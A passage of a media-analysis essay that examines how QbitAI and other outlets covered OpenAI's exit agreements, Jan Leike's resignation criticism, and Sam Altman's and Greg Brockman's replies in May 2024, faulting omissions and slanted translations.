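These terms make a friendly farewell weaker evidence of what a departing employee thought. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what Sutskever had signed, if anything, and he may have meant every word. But an employee leaving in despair over safety would have had a strong financial reason to write something similar, or to write nothing. The terms also make Leike's thread more persuasive, since people rarely risk that much money to exaggerate a grievance.

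QbitAI covered the agreements prominently, warning in its headline that employees who complain on leaving lose their equity and explaining in its opening that refusing to sign counts as giving up one's shares. But it introduced the agreements as "more gossip" (更多的八卦) and described a "tough nut" who would not sign and was now spilling secrets, adding 笑死 ("dying of laughter") in brackets. Piper's report was based on a document she had read, so QbitAI should not have presented it as gossip.

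Altman replied on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but he admitted that the exit documents had contained a clause allowing it. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel former employees' equity. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the agreements.

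### The replies to Leike

In a short first reply, Altman thanked Leike for his work on alignment research and "safety culture", which Leike had said OpenAI neglected, and said he was sad to see him go. He conceded Leike's main point in general terms, writing "he's right we have a lot more to do", and promised a longer post within a couple of days.

QbitAI's summary of Altman's reply included his thanks, his sadness and his promise of a longer post, but left out his concession. It presented the promise as the important line and began its translation with 等着 ("just you wait"), which makes Altman's mild wording sound like the start of a fight. The reply got less space than Leike's criticism, which is reasonable because the reply was one short post and the criticism was a thread of thirteen. Omitting the concession is harder to defend, because it was the only part of the reply that addressed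 whether Leike was right.

The longer post, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, came on 18 May. They argued that OpenAI had warned the world early about the risks of AGI and had released its models carefully. They expected the work to get harder and were willing to delay releases that did not meet their safety standard. They wrote that there was no proven way to reach AGI safely, so the company would have to learn from testing and experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement "lengthy but ultimately vague". Altman and Brockman did not say how much computing power the Superalignment team had received, or why it had been refused more. Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily's article, dated 19 May in China, still told readers to expect Altman's long post in the next few days.
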